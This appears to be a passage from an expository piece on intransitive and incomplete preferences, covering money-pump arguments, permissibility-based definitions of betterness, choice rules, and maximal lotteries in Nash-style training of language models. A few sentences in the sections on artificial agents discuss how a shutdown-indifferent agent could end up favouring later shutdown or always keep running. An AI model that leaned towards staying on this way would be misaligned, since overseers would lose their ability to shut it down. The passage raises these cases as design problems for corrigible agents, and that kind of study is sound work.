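Critics of backward induction reply that it assumes the agent would trust itself to choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. The academic's reasoning about the first offer depends on what she would do after refusing it. If refusing is irrational, perhaps she shouldn't assume that her later choices would be rational.

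Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the objection with a different sequence. The academic starts with A. The dean first invites her to pay $20 and keep A. If she pays, the offers end. If she refuses, he offers her B in exchange for A at no charge. If she refuses again, he offers her C on the same terms.

She would take C at the last offer, and B at the offer before it because she prefers B to C. Her choice at the beginning is therefore between B and A with $20 spent. She prefers A even with $20 spent, so she pays the dean for nothing.

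This argument relies less on trust in backward induction, because each rational choice ends the sequence. If refusing to pay were rational, the academic could still trust herself to choose rationally when the dean offered B. If she refused B too, a rational choice at the next offer would give her C, which she likes less. She would therefore take B. But she would rather pay $20 and keep A, so refusing to pay isn't rational.

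Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the sequence until the agent pays over a million dollars to keep what it has. Each time the agent refuses an offer, it receives another that costs one cent less, and the options are arranged so that it always prefers the more expensive one. The argument requires that a one-cent difference never change the agent's preferences, however much money is already at stake. An agent that stops caring about the contracts once the price reaches $1,000 would lose less.

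Other pumps don't depend on backward induction. In Tom Dougherty's, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. The trader offers to exchange a unit of A for one of C, a unit of C for one of B, and, for a fee, a unit of B for one of A. The agent prefers to accept each trade whatever it does about the others, but if it accepts all three, it has paid to get its original units back. The pump works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preference for an extra unit doesn't depend on how many it already has.

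In John Cantwell's example, an agent chooses among three pairs of options: A with a fee or B for free, B with a fee or C for free, and C with a fee or A for free. In each pair it prefers to pay, so it always pays for something that another pair offered for free. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, citing Ahmed's *Exploiting Cyclic Preference* (2016), don't think this counts as exploitation, because the agent may end up with something better than it started with and it is not clear that anyone profits at its expense.

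An agent can also do badly without paying anyone. In a sequence from Rabinowicz's *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (2001), a cyclic agent that uses backward induction ends up with A when it could have had A and some extra money.

### Can a cyclic agent defend itself?

Rabinowicz accepts that cyclic agents are open to exploitation but denies that this proves their preferences irrational. We can judge an attitude by its effects or by whether the agent has good grounds for it. Someone who expects brainwashing to make her too sceptical has good grounds to disagree now with her future opinion, even though a persistent bookmaker can profit from the disagreement. Rabinowicz suggests that the many dimensions of the options might provide good grounds for cyclic preferences too. He recognises that the analogy is imperfect, because the cyclic agent doesn't expect its judgement to get worse.

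He also describes a couple who share their possessions. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. A trader can get the wife to exchange A for C, the husband to exchange C for B, and the wife to exchange B for A, charging a fee each time. Neither has cyclic preferences, and each trade makes sense to the person who agrees to it. Rabinowicz thinks one person's decisions at different times can be related in the same way. It is desirable for them to fit together, but he doesn't think rationality requires it.

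This defence is of little use to someone designing an artificial agent, because a purchasing system that will pay large sums for what it already owns is a bad one, whether or not its preferences are irrational.

Edward McClennen makes a more practical proposal, resolute choice, in which the agent picks an acceptable outcome from those it can reach, adopts a plan that leads to it, and sticks to the plan. The academic might plan to trade twice and stop at B, having spent $40. When the dean offers her A for another $20, she refuses, because adopting the plan has changed how she evaluates the offer. Rabinowicz agrees that this protects her, but he regards such self-control as a useful ability rather than a requirement of rationality.

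A resolute agent needs an acceptable outcome to plan for. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can rationally choose something from the full set of options, and vicious if it can't, so a resolute agent with a vicious cycle has nothing to plan for. Which cycles are benign depends on the rule for choosing from a cyclic menu. Even a benign cycle doesn't protect an agent that relies on backward induction, because the agent never gets to choose from the full set during the pump. For the same reason, Handfield's proposal to test transitivity within a fixed set of options doesn't protect an agent whose choices between pairs still cycle.

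A forum post, *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, questions the assumption that an agent's choice at each point depends only on what lies ahead. An agent that remembers its earlier trades could refuse the one that would complete the cycle. The post concludes only that the assumption is very restrictive, not that cyclic preferences are acceptable.

In the forum discussion *a confusion about preference orderings*, some participants hold that an agent's preferences should concern whole histories of the world. Keeping A and buying it back after three trades would then be different options, and the academic might not have returned to where she started. The original poster objects that money-pump arguments would make no sense on this view. It would certainly make them harder to state, since someone could describe almost any series of purchases as the history the agent wanted.

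Temkin and Rachels answer more simply that a rational agent wouldn't always act on its cyclic judgements. Temkin points out that people also want their lives to go well, which gives them a reason not to let a trader ruin them. Handfield replies that this doesn't help when no money is involved. Suppose an agent can choose any of the nine pains for free. If it looks for a pain that none of the others is better than, it won't find one, and if it then picks at random, it may pick the torture.

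One response is to separate what is better from what the agent has most reason to do. *Making Non-Transitive Betterness Behave* (2018) presents two functions that turn a non-transitive ranking of value into a transitive ranking of what to do. An agent could use such a function to act consistently while still judging that the pains form a cycle. But its decision rule would then be transitive, so this response defends cyclic betterness as an account of value but not as a decision rule.

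## Betterness defined by what it is permissible to choose

So far we have started with what is better and asked what an agent should do about it. We can also work in the other direction and define betterness by what an agent may choose. The simplest definition looks at one pair at a time:

X ≽ Y if and only if it is permissible to choose X when X and Y are the only options.

On this definition, X is better than Y if choosing X is permissible and choosing Y is not. The two are equally good if both choices are permissible, and unranked if neither is. This resembles Samuelson's definition of preference through choice, but it is based on the choices an agent is permitted to make rather than the choices it actually makes.

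### Complete but not transitive

Let X again be the musical career, Y the legal career, and Y+ the legal career with a slightly higher salary. It seems permissible to choose either career, whether or not the legal one comes with the raise, but not to choose Y over Y+.

| Options | Permissible choices | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y | either | X ~ Y |
| X and Y+ | either | X ~ Y+ |
| Y and Y+ | only Y+ | Y+ ≻ Y |

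Y is therefore at least as good as X, and X is at least as good as Y+, but Y is not at least as good as Y+, so the relation is not transitive. It is complete, because at least one option in every pair is permissible to choose. Strict betterness does not form a cycle, because Y+ is strictly better than Y and no other pair has a strictly better option.

The same thing happens with any transitive relation that has preferential gaps, provided that a choice is permissible whenever the other option isn't better. The definition turns every gap into a tie and leaves the strict comparisons unchanged. The resulting relation is complete and quasi-transitive, and it is transitive exactly when the original relation had no preferential gaps.

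A possible objection is that it is sometimes permissible to choose something worse. In an example from Michael Slote, a hotel manager gives a poor family an ordinary room, which is good enough, although he thinks the presidential suite is better. If his choice is permissible, the definition implies that the room is at least as good as the suite. Rabinowicz (2008) replies in *Value Relations* that such examples mix two standards. The suite is better as accommodation, but the room may be equally good as shelter. The definition therefore works only if we keep the standard fixed when we ask what is permissible.

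### Mandler's choice between two properties

The economist Michael Mandler argues in *A difficult choice in preference theory* (2001) that rationality implies "completeness or transitivity but not both". His argument depends on two meanings of "preference".

If a preference is a judgement about welfare, completeness is implausible, because a rational person may be unable to say of some pairs of options either that one would leave her better off or that they would leave her equally well off. If a preference is instead what she chooses, completeness is easy to defend, because we can always make her choose, but her choices can then violate transitivity without being irrational. *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (Mandler 2005) returned to this link between incomplete preference and intransitive choice. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman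 2023) cites it for the contrast between psychological preference, which we naturally take to be incomplete, and revealed preference, which we don't.

As we saw, an agent's choices may fit both an incomplete, transitive description and a complete, intransitive one. On Mandler's account, both descriptions can be true because they can describe different relations. The person choosing a career has incomplete and transitive judgements, while her permissible choices form a complete and intransitive relation. It would be a mistake to defend completeness by pointing to her choices and transitivity by pointing to her judgements, then conclude that a single relation has both properties.

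### Requirements and permissions

Rabinowicz defines betterness by what rationality requires us to prefer. This follows a tradition going back to Franz Brentano, on which something is valuable if it is a fitting object of a favourable attitude. Joshua Gert's contribution was to distinguish required preferences from permissible ones. Rabinowicz uses the distinction to define four relations:

- X is better than Y if rationality requires preferring X to Y.
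- X and Y are equally good if rationality requires indifference.
- X and Y are on a par if it is permissible to prefer X and also permissible to prefer Y.
- X and Y are incomparable if neither a preference nor indifference is permissible.

The last condition is hard to meet. Rabinowicz's most promising example is a mother who has to choose which of her children to save. It seems wrong for her to prefer either child's survival or to be indifferent, though he wonders whether these attitudes would be immoral rather than irrational.

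Gert represented permissible preferences by giving each option a range of strengths with which one may prefer it. On his model, one option is better than another if the bottom of its range is above the top of the other's. Rabinowicz shows that the model can't represent some ordinary cases. Suppose someone can travel to Australia or South Africa, with or without a $100 bonus. The bonus improves each trip but doesn't make it better than the other trip.

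If plain Australia's range reaches at least as high as plain South Africa's, then the range for Australia with the bonus is entirely above plain South Africa's, because it is entirely above plain Australia's. That makes Australia with the bonus better than plain South Africa, which it isn't supposed to be. If plain South Africa's range reaches higher, the same argument works with the countries swapped.

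Rabinowicz solves this by considering permissible orderings of all the options together. He calls the set of these orderings K, and one option is better than another if it ranks higher in every ordering in K. Suppose K contains only two orderings of the careers.

| | First ordering | Second ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top | X | Y+ |
| Middle | Y+ | Y |
| Bottom | Y | X |

Both orderings put Y+ above Y, so Y+ is better. They disagree about X, which is therefore on a par with both legal careers.

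Betterness in this sense is transitive if every ordering in K is transitive. If A is above B and B is above C in every ordering, then A is above C in every ordering.

Permissions don't combine in this way, because they can come from different orderings. The second ordering makes it permissible to choose Y over X, and the first makes it permissible to choose X over Y+, but no ordering supports both choices, and none supports choosing Y over Y+. A chain of requirements, by contrast, holds within each ordering, so the same careers give a transitive relation on Rabinowicz's account and an intransitive one on the simple definition.

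Rabinowicz's account also changes how weak and strict betterness are related, because weak betterness can hold in only one direction without making either option strictly better. Suppose there are only two permissible orderings, one that ranks X above Y and one that ranks them equally. On his account, X is then at least as good as Y but not the reverse, yet X isn't better than Y because it is permissible to be indifferent between them.

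The proof of transitivity won't persuade someone who believes that betterness can be cyclic. It assumes that permissible preferences are themselves transitive, and Rabinowicz admits that this assumption is less certain than many people take the transitivity of betterness to be. It also assumes that the requirements of rationality apply to whole orderings. If they applied to each pair separately, they could require preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, as majority rule did with the three philosophers. No transitive ordering meets all three requirements, so K would be empty. Rabinowicz excludes this case by assuming that at least one ordering is always permissible.

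Another objection is that preferring X to Y may involve judging that X is better. If X and Y are on a par, both permissible preferences would then involve false judgements. In 2008, Rabinowicz answered this by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. In *The Fitting-Attitude Analysis of Value Relations and the Preferences vs. Value Judgements*, Rossi (2017) argues that none of Rabinowicz's three responses succeeds and proposes defining parity through preferences that are only relatively permissible. In *Value relations revisited*, Rabinowicz concedes that his first model is open to several objections and redefines preference as a difference in how much someone favours each option.

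### Why start with permission?

We could try replacing permission with obligation in the simple definition and say that X ≽ Y if choosing Y is not obligatory. Many philosophers would see no difference, because they define a permissible act as one we aren't obligated to avoid. Gustafsson (2020) argues in *Permissibility Is the Only Feasible Deontic Primitive* that this definition of a permissible act is mistaken.

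Without a legal system, nothing is legally obligatory or forbidden, but nothing is legally permissible either, since there is no law for an act to conform to. Gustafsson thinks morality works the same way. According to moral error theory, every claim that an act is obligatory, forbidden or permissible is false. On a maximally permissive view, every act is permissible. Both views imply that nothing is obligatory, so a definition of permissibility that uses only obligation cannot distinguish between them.

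He therefore defines obligation in terms of permission. An act is obligatory if it is permissible and not doing it is impermissible. When X and Y are the only options, not choosing X means choosing Y, so choosing X is obligatory exactly when X is better than Y on the simple definition.

This definition rules out dilemmas in which an act and its omission are both obligatory. Gustafsson accepts that someone who thinks such dilemmas are possible can't define obligation in terms of permission. Betterness defined by permissible choice has the same limitation, because X and Y can't each be better than the other.

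His argument also shows that the definition alone does not determine whether betterness is complete. If no standard applies to a pair, neither choice is permissible and the pair is unranked. If we instead counted a choice as permissible whenever there is no obligation against it, the same pair would be tied.

### From pairs to menus

The simple definition covers only pairs of options. A natural extension is that an option is permissible in a larger menu if it is permissible against each of the others. When all three careers are available, X and Y+ pass this test, and Y fails because choosing it over Y+ is impermissible.

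When A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, each option is worse than one of the others, so none is permissible. This can't happen in a finite menu if the relation is complete and acyclic. We can start with any option and move to a better one whenever the current one is impermissible. Without a cycle we never return to an earlier option, so we eventually reach a permissible one. The intransitivity that comes from gaps therefore always leaves the agent a permissible option.

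Oddly, adding Y+ makes Y impermissible but leaves X permissible, even though X and Y are equally good on the simple definition. With a complete and transitive ranking, two tied options are always either both permissible or both impermissible.

Pairwise permissions can also allow too much. Suppose a traveller can choose a holiday in Australia, one in South Africa, or one split between the two. The traveller may rank Australia first, the split holiday second and South Africa third, or the reverse, but no other ordering is permissible. The split holiday is permissible against either alternative alone, but when all three are available, every permissible ordering ranks another holiday above it.

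Rabinowicz gives a more complicated example with six options. He tentatively suggests that an option is worth choosing if at least one permissible ordering ranks nothing above it. On that test, the split holiday is permissible in each pair but not in the menu of all three. Adding a third permissible ordering that ranks the split holiday first would make it permissible in the menu of three without changing any pairwise permission. An agent therefore needs more than a table of pairs to determine what it may choose from a larger menu.

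### Obligations that depend on a condition

Parent asks how the properties of betterness affect the logic of conditional obligation. This logic covers duties that arise only in certain circumstances, such as when someone has violated another duty. For example, people should keep their promises, but someone who breaks one should apologise.

This framework defines obligation and permission in terms of betterness. A relation ≽ ranks possible worlds, and B is obligatory given A if B is true in all the best worlds where A is true. B is permissible given A if its negation is not obligatory given A.

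Parent considers two meanings of "best". Under maximality, a world is best if no available world is better. Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* proposes a stricter rule, strong maximality. This rule also excludes a world if a chain of ties connects it to one that is worse than some available world.

Parent illustrates the difference with another trip to Australia, which is better with a $100 bonus than without. In a series of other worlds, the traveller gets no bonus and also visits the dentist, and the pain increases imperceptibly from one world to the next until it is excruciating. Each world ties with the one before, but the last is so different from the trip with the bonus that the two are unranked. Maximality counts the excruciating world as one of the best, since nothing is better than it. Strong maximality excludes it because a chain of ties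 connects it to the trip with neither bonus nor dentist, which is worse than the trip with the bonus.

Parent proves that the valid principles are the same whether we require betterness to be transitive, quasi-transitive, acyclic or Suzumura consistent, or require nothing at all. This holds under both rules, and the resulting logic is Lennart Åqvist's system E.

A cycle can leave no best worlds, and then everything is obligatory, because any claim about "all the best worlds" is trivially true. Ruling out cycles still adds nothing, because an infinite series of ever better worlds has no best member either, even if betterness is transitive. To guarantee that whatever is obligatory is also permissible, we have to assume separately that there are best worlds whenever the condition is possible.

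Maximality depends only on strict comparisons, so X and Y+ are best under this rule whether X is unranked against the legal careers or tied with them.

Whether X is unranked or tied with both legal careers matters under strong maximality, Bradley's rule, even though both descriptions fit the same pairwise choices. If X is unranked, X and Y+ are still best. If X is tied with both, a chain of ties links all three options, and Y is worse than Y+, so none of them is best. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves something to choose if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent. The complete description, with ties, violates this condition because Y is at least as good as X, X is at least as good as Y+, and Y+ is better than Y.

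Parent finds that one other condition, that betterness is an interval order, does change the logic. A relation is an interval order if every option is at least as good as itself and, whenever a ≽ b and c ≽ d, either a ≽ d or c ≽ b. Gert's ranges produce interval orders if we count overlapping ranges as ties. Under maximality, the condition adds an axiom called disjunctive rationality: if C is obligatory given that A or B holds, then either C is obligatory given A or C is obligatory given B.

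The four trips show how this axiom can fail. If a traveller must choose between plain Australia and South Africa with the bonus, either is permissible, so taking the bonus isn't obligatory. The same is true if the choice is between plain South Africa and Australia with the bonus. But if all four trips are available, only the two with the bonus are best, so taking the bonus is obligatory.

Under strong maximality, the interval order condition adds a stronger axiom, equivalent to rational monotony, the principle that an obligation given A still holds when we add any further fact that is permissible given A. The interval order condition implies completeness, because putting a ≽ a and b ≽ b into it gives a ≽ b or b ≽ a. Someone who wants to keep gaps therefore can't accept it, but a ranking with gaps can still satisfy disjunctive rationality. Under maximality, the same careers are best whether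 X is unranked or tied with both legal careers, and the version with ties is an interval order.

### Permissions for an artificial agent

In *On Some Weakened Forms of Transitivity in the Logic of Norms*, Parent applies these results to the design of automated reasoners, because the conclusions a reasoner can draw from its stored knowledge depend on its logic. He and his colleagues have also used a proof assistant, a program for constructing and checking formal proofs, to automate reasoning in system E.

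His theorem is useful to a designer who doesn't know whether betterness is transitive, because the same basic rules of inference are correct either way. The theorem doesn't help the designer decide which worlds are better, and a reasoner that derives obligations still needs a way to act on them.

With Parent's definition of permission, a reasoner whose ranking contains no comparisons will conclude that anything possible is permissible, because every world is then best under the rule of maximality. That may be a bad default for an agent that works from instructions. Gustafsson points out that if nobody has told a child either to smoke or not to smoke, the child can't claim to have received permission. A designer who doesn't want an agent to treat silence as permission has to represent permissions separately.

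The simple definition would be easy to apply to an agent like Thornley's, which picks at random when it lacks a preference. We could count a choice as permissible if the agent has some chance of making it. But an agent need not choose at random among its permissible options. If an early shutdown and a late one are both permissible, the agent can always choose the late one without doing anything impermissible. A designer who wants the agent not to favour later shutdowns therefore has to specify how it picks among its permissible options.

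## Rules for choosing from a menu

A choice rule specifies which options on a menu an agent may choose, given a betterness relation. If the relation is complete and transitive, every finite menu has at least one option that is at least as good as every other, and the obvious rule is to choose such an option. If the relation is incomplete or intransitive, there may be no such option, so a designer has to decide what the agent should do instead.

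### Optimal and maximal options

In *Reason and Justice* (2016), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option on the menu, and maximal if no other option is better. Every optimal option is maximal, but a maximal option may not be optimal if the menu contains unranked pairs.

The three careers show the difference if the musical career X is unranked against both legal careers, Y and the better-paid Y+.

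| Option | At least as good as every other? | Is another option better? |
|---|---|---|
| X | no, unranked against Y and Y+ | no |
| Y | no, worse than Y+ and unranked against X | yes, Y+ |
| Y+ | no, unranked against X | no |

No career is optimal, so an agent that insists on an optimal option has nothing to choose. Maximality allows X and Y+.

In Sen's own example, Ashraf can stop only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. After reasoning as far as he can, Ashraf may find that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He still has good reason to accept either of them rather than the destruction of all of Iraq. Sen thinks that Ashraf's reasoning is then complete. The fact that ranking every pair would make decisions easier doesn't show that every pair is ranked.

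Sen calls incompleteness "assertive" when it is the settled result of reasoning and "tentative" when more information or thought might remove it. As he wrote in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), we may have to choose before we have finished judging. Buridan's ass starved because it couldn't tell which of two haystacks was better, which is a case of tentative incompleteness. It should have eaten one of them, since either was better than starving.

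Maximality leaves something to choose from every finite menu if and only if strict betterness is acyclic. Acyclicity is sufficient by the earlier argument about permissible options, which also works for incomplete relations. It is necessary because a menu containing only the options in a cycle has no maximal option.

Parent shows that quasi-transitivity also guarantees that every option maximality excludes is worse than some option it allows. Acyclicity doesn't guarantee this, as the three cars show. Maximality excludes C because B is better than C, but it excludes B too. The only car it allows is A, which ties with C.

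### Consistency across menus

Sen also formulated two conditions on how choices from different menus should fit together. Condition alpha requires that if a rule allows an option from a menu, it still allows that option when other options are removed. For example, the fastest runner in the world must also be the fastest in her own country. Maximality satisfies alpha for any betterness relation, because removing options can't add a better one.

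Condition beta requires that if a rule allows two options from one menu, it must allow both or neither when we add more options. Maximality violates this condition. It allows both X and Y from a menu of the two, but adding Y+ rules out Y and not X.

Beta is plausible if the options a rule allows together are always equally good, since anything better than one should then be better than the other. But X and Y aren't equally good. Y+ is better than Y and unranked against X, so it would be strange if adding Y+ to the menu affected both in the same way.

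If a rule satisfies alpha and beta and allows at least one option from every finite menu, the options it allows are always the menu's top options under a single complete and transitive ranking. A violation of beta is therefore evidence that the agent is not maximising a utility function. An experimenter can look for gaps by improving an existing option or by adding an improved one to the menu.

### Filling the gaps

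A relation is Suzumura consistent if no cycle of weak comparisons includes a strict one. Kotaro Suzumura proved that a relation is consistent in this sense if and only if some complete and transitive ranking preserves all its comparisons, including which ones are strict. This strengthened Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem that transitivity is sufficient for such a ranking to exist.

Such a ranking can't contain a forbidden circle. Suppose A is better than B, and a chain of weak comparisons leads from B back to A. A transitive ranking that preserved the chain would make B at least as good as A, which contradicts A being better than B.

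If there is no such circle, we can build the ranking from the top. We treat two options as tied if a chain of weak comparisons leads from each to the other. This sorts the options into groups, at least one of which has no chain leading to it from outside. We rank that group first, then repeat the process with the remaining options to fill each lower rank. The ranking preserves every strict comparison, because consistency prevents the better option and the worse one from being in the same group.

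Lahiri (2002), in *A simple proof of Suzumura's extension theorem for finite domains with applications*, also considers relations that contain only strict comparisons. Such a relation can be extended to a strict ranking of all the options if and only if it has no cycles. An agent with gaps but no ties therefore only needs to avoid cycles for its preferences to be extendable in this way.

When X is unranked against both legal careers, there are five ways to complete the ranking. X can go above Y+, level with Y+, between Y+ and Y, level with Y, or below Y. But if X is tied with both, the ranking can't be completed, because no transitive ranking can put X level with two careers when one is better than the other. Suzumura consistency is therefore the formal version of Jeffrey's requirement that it be possible to fill the gaps.

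It also helps explain strong maximality, Bradley's stricter rule. If a relation on a finite menu is Suzumura consistent, an option is strongly maximal exactly when at least one of the possible complete rankings puts it at the top. Ordinary maximality can allow more options. For example, it allowed the Australian trip with excruciating dental work, but any complete ranking that preserves the chain of ties must put that trip below the one with the bonus.

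Suzumura consistency doesn't guarantee an optimal option, as the three careers show. Sen likewise says in *The importance of incompleteness* that the condition leads towards maximality rather than full optimality.

### Picking from what is left

An agent that may choose X or Y+ still has to pick one. In *Choice and Market Design*, Alva and Doğan (2021) describe two ways to interpret a rule that returns several options. The chooser may be indifferent between them, or the rule may be one stage in a procedure that makes the final choice later. An agent with gaps needs the later stage even though it isn't indifferent between the options.

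The simplest method is to pick at random, as agents that lack a preference do by Thornley's definition. But the probabilities then depend on how we count the options. If X and Y+ are available, an agent that gives every maximal option an equal chance chooses each career half the time. If the law firm offers Y+ in two identical offices, the agent becomes a lawyer two-thirds of the time. Anyone can therefore influence the agent by adding copies of an option. A designer can prevent this by grouping the options and having the agent randomise between groups, which is roughly what training for equally likely trajectory-lengths does.

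Another method is to keep the status quo unless something better is available. Someone who already has career Y will move to Y+ but not to X, while someone who has X will stay there. The two people face the same menu and have the same preferences but end up in different careers. Thornley's objection was that some choices have no obvious status quo. The rule can also be risky when there is one. If a designer treats continued operation as the status quo, an agent with no preference about when it shuts down will always choose to keep running. (Other rules depend on which options the agent turned down earlier, and they matter mainly as a defence against money pumps.)

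When neither option is better, the agent could also use a second criterion, such as taking the career that starts soonest. Suppose Y starts first, then X, then Y+. The agent will choose Y over X, and X over Y+, because the chosen career starts sooner. But it will choose Y+ over Y because Y+ is better. Its choices therefore form a cycle, although its preferences were incomplete and had no cycle. It also violates alpha, because it chooses X from all three careers but not from X and Y.

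The cycle disappears if Y+ starts before Y. The agent's choices then follow a complete and transitive ranking, so its behaviour no longer shows any gaps.

Any fixed rule that picks one winner from every pair either ranks the options transitively or creates a cycle. In both cases the agent reliably chooses the same option from each pair, so it has complete preferences on Thornley's definition. A designer who wants the agent to keep gaps in its preferences therefore has to let its choices depend on chance or on something besides the menu, such as what the agent already has.

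### When every option is worse than another

Cycles, which can come from a series of small trade-offs or from combining several dimensions, are a bigger problem because maximality may leave nothing to choose. They also make alpha impossible to satisfy if the agent always takes the better of two options. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Whichever option the agent chooses from all three, one of the others is better, so the agent would reject its choice if those two were the only options.

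Social choice theorists have proposed several rules for such menus. The simplest versions assume that one option in every pair is strictly better. The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set whose members are all better than everything outside it. Option A covers option B if A is better than B and better than everything that B is better than. The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers.

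We can compare them by adding a fourth philosopher, D, to the earlier example of majority rule over three dimensions. D scores half a point less than C on each dimension.

| | Depth | Elegance | Funniness | Better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | C, D |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | A, D |
| D | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | A |

D is better than A, A than B, B than C, and C than D, so every philosopher is in the top cycle, including D, whose work is worse than C's in every respect. The uncovered set contains the other three but excludes D, because C is better than D and also better than A, the only philosopher D is better than.

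The top cycle is even less helpful in the spectrum of pains. All nine pains form a single cycle, so the rule allows any of them to be chosen, including the month of torture. To find the uncovered set, we would also need to know how the pains compare when they are neither neighbours nor at opposite ends of the spectrum.

### Maximal lotteries

Instead of returning a set of options, a rule can return a probability for each. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe one such rule, maximal lotteries, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. It requires more information than a ranking, because it uses the margin by which one option is preferred to another:

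M(A, B) = P(A ≻ B) − P(B ≻ A)

Here P(A ≻ B) is the proportion of people who prefer A to B. A lottery p is maximal if, when we draw one option from p and another from any rival lottery q, the average margin in favour of p's option is zero or more. We only need to check rivals that offer a single option for certain, since the margin against any other rival is an average of the margins against these.

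Suppose the margins are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. These correspond to 60%, 70% and 80% of the comparisons. If the lottery gives A, B and C the probabilities a, b and c, three conditions have to hold:

- Against A: 0.6c − 0.2b ≥ 0, so 3c ≥ b.
- Against B: 0.2a − 0.4c ≥ 0, so a ≥ 2c.
- Against C: 0.4b − 0.6a ≥ 0, so b ≥ 1.5a.

Together they give b ≥ 1.5a ≥ 3c ≥ b, so all these quantities must be equal. Therefore a = 2c and b = 3c. The probabilities sum to 1, so c is 1/6, a is 1/3 and b is 1/2.

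In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. C therefore gets the lowest probability even though it has the largest single win. A rule that looked only at average performance would miss this, because B and C each win 55% of their comparisons on average. (Some of the individual judges in this example must be inconsistent too. A person with a transitive ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps, so the percentages for a group of such people couldn't sum to more than 200.)

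A maximal lottery always exists, and if a majority prefers one option to each of the others, that option gets a probability of 1. In the philosophers example, if we treat the three dimensions as voters, A, B and C get 1/3 each and D gets 0. Adding an exact copy of an option leaves the other options' probabilities unchanged, which isn't true of a rule that gives every maximal option an equal chance. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near-copy can change the lottery, however small the difference.

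The rule also doesn't protect a cyclic agent from a money pump. When only two options are available, the maximal lottery gives the preferred one with certainty, so the academic with cyclic preferences will still accept each of the dean's trades.

### Training language models on inconsistent comparisons

Maximal lotteries have a practical use in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, people compare pairs of responses to a prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each response y a number r(y). In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is assumed to be

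P(y ≻ y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high rewards. A single number per response can't represent a cycle, but *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes both pooled human judgements and language models' judgements as routinely intransitive.

Halpern and colleagues explain that, with enough data and no limits on the reward model, this method ranks responses by how often they win against a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking is closely related to the Borda count in voting, and it can overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people. Two rank red first, green second and blue third, and three rank blue first, red second and green third. Red wins 7 pairwise comparisons and blue wins 6, so red gets the higher reward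 even though most people put blue first.

Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2023, Nash learning from human feedback. It treats training as a game between two policies, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible responses. A policy wins if people prefer its response to its opponent's. The goal is a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

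max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

For one prompt with a finite set of responses, the solution is a maximal lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this assuming that people indifferent between two responses pick one at random. In practice, developers train the model against versions of itself and penalise it for moving too far from the original model, so the result is a compromise between the maximal lottery and the original model's behaviour.

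Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked it to name a favourite colour and trained it on 2,048 artificial comparisons. With the five people above, the model trained by RLHF almost always answered red, while the one trained by a method from the Nash family almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue, which violated alpha even though the group's preferences contained no cycle.

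The researchers also simulated three people whose rankings produce a cycle. The Nash method gave each colour about a third of the time, and RLHF settled on green, although nothing in the preferences favoured it. The experiment confirms the theory in a very simple setting, with three one-word answers and preferences that the researchers chose.

A theoretical argument also supports the method when people's preferences differ in strength. Comparisons record which response someone prefers but not how much it matters to them, so any method that relies on them may choose a response with low average utility. Halpern and colleagues report worst-case results for the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. The results depend on a parameter η, which measures how reliably people pick the response that is better for them. When η is large, the ratio is at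 most about η/2 for a maximal lottery, and no method that uses one comparison per person can guarantee a lower ratio. For RLHF without the penalty, the ratio can reach at least about η.

It is less clear how much cycles matter in real training. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) compared models trained with several Nash methods, using a learned preference model as the judge. One method's model did worse than another's against the original model, but beat that other method's model in direct comparisons. No single score for each model could produce this pattern. But comparisons between whole models can be intransitive even if every response has a fixed score, just as some sets of dice beat one another in a circle, so the result doesn't show that the judge was inconsistent about individual responses.

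Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested a successor called Direct Nash Optimization in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*. In each of three rounds, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and a stronger model adds one. An annotator model rates all the responses, and training uses pairs with clearly different ratings. After a correction for length, the win rate of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, against OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

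These gains are large, but each comes from a single run in 2024. GPT-4o supplied the added responses, rated the candidates and judged the results, and judges tend to give higher scores to models trained on their own output. Leaving out the stronger model's responses was one of several changes that lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points, which suggests that part of the gain came from learning from a better model.

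The experiment also provides little evidence about cycles. In theory, Direct Nash Optimization converges on the solution to the game, but Tsai and colleagues note that the practical version lacks this guarantee. It uses a separate rating for each response, and ratings for the same prompt can't form a cycle. The benefits may therefore have little to do with intransitive preferences.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* discusses Stackelberg methods, in which the players move in turn. In one of these, a leader gives a response and a follower learns to give another that people prefer. If preferences form a cycle, the follower can improve on any response the leader gives. In the example with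 margins, the follower would answer A with C, C with B, and B with A.

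## Choice under risk with incomparable outcomes

An agent that doesn't know what its options will bring has to compare lotteries. If its preferences are complete, it can give each outcome a utility and compare the lotteries' average utilities. This doesn't work for an agent with incomplete preferences, because a single number for each outcome would rank every pair. Such an agent can use several utility functions instead.

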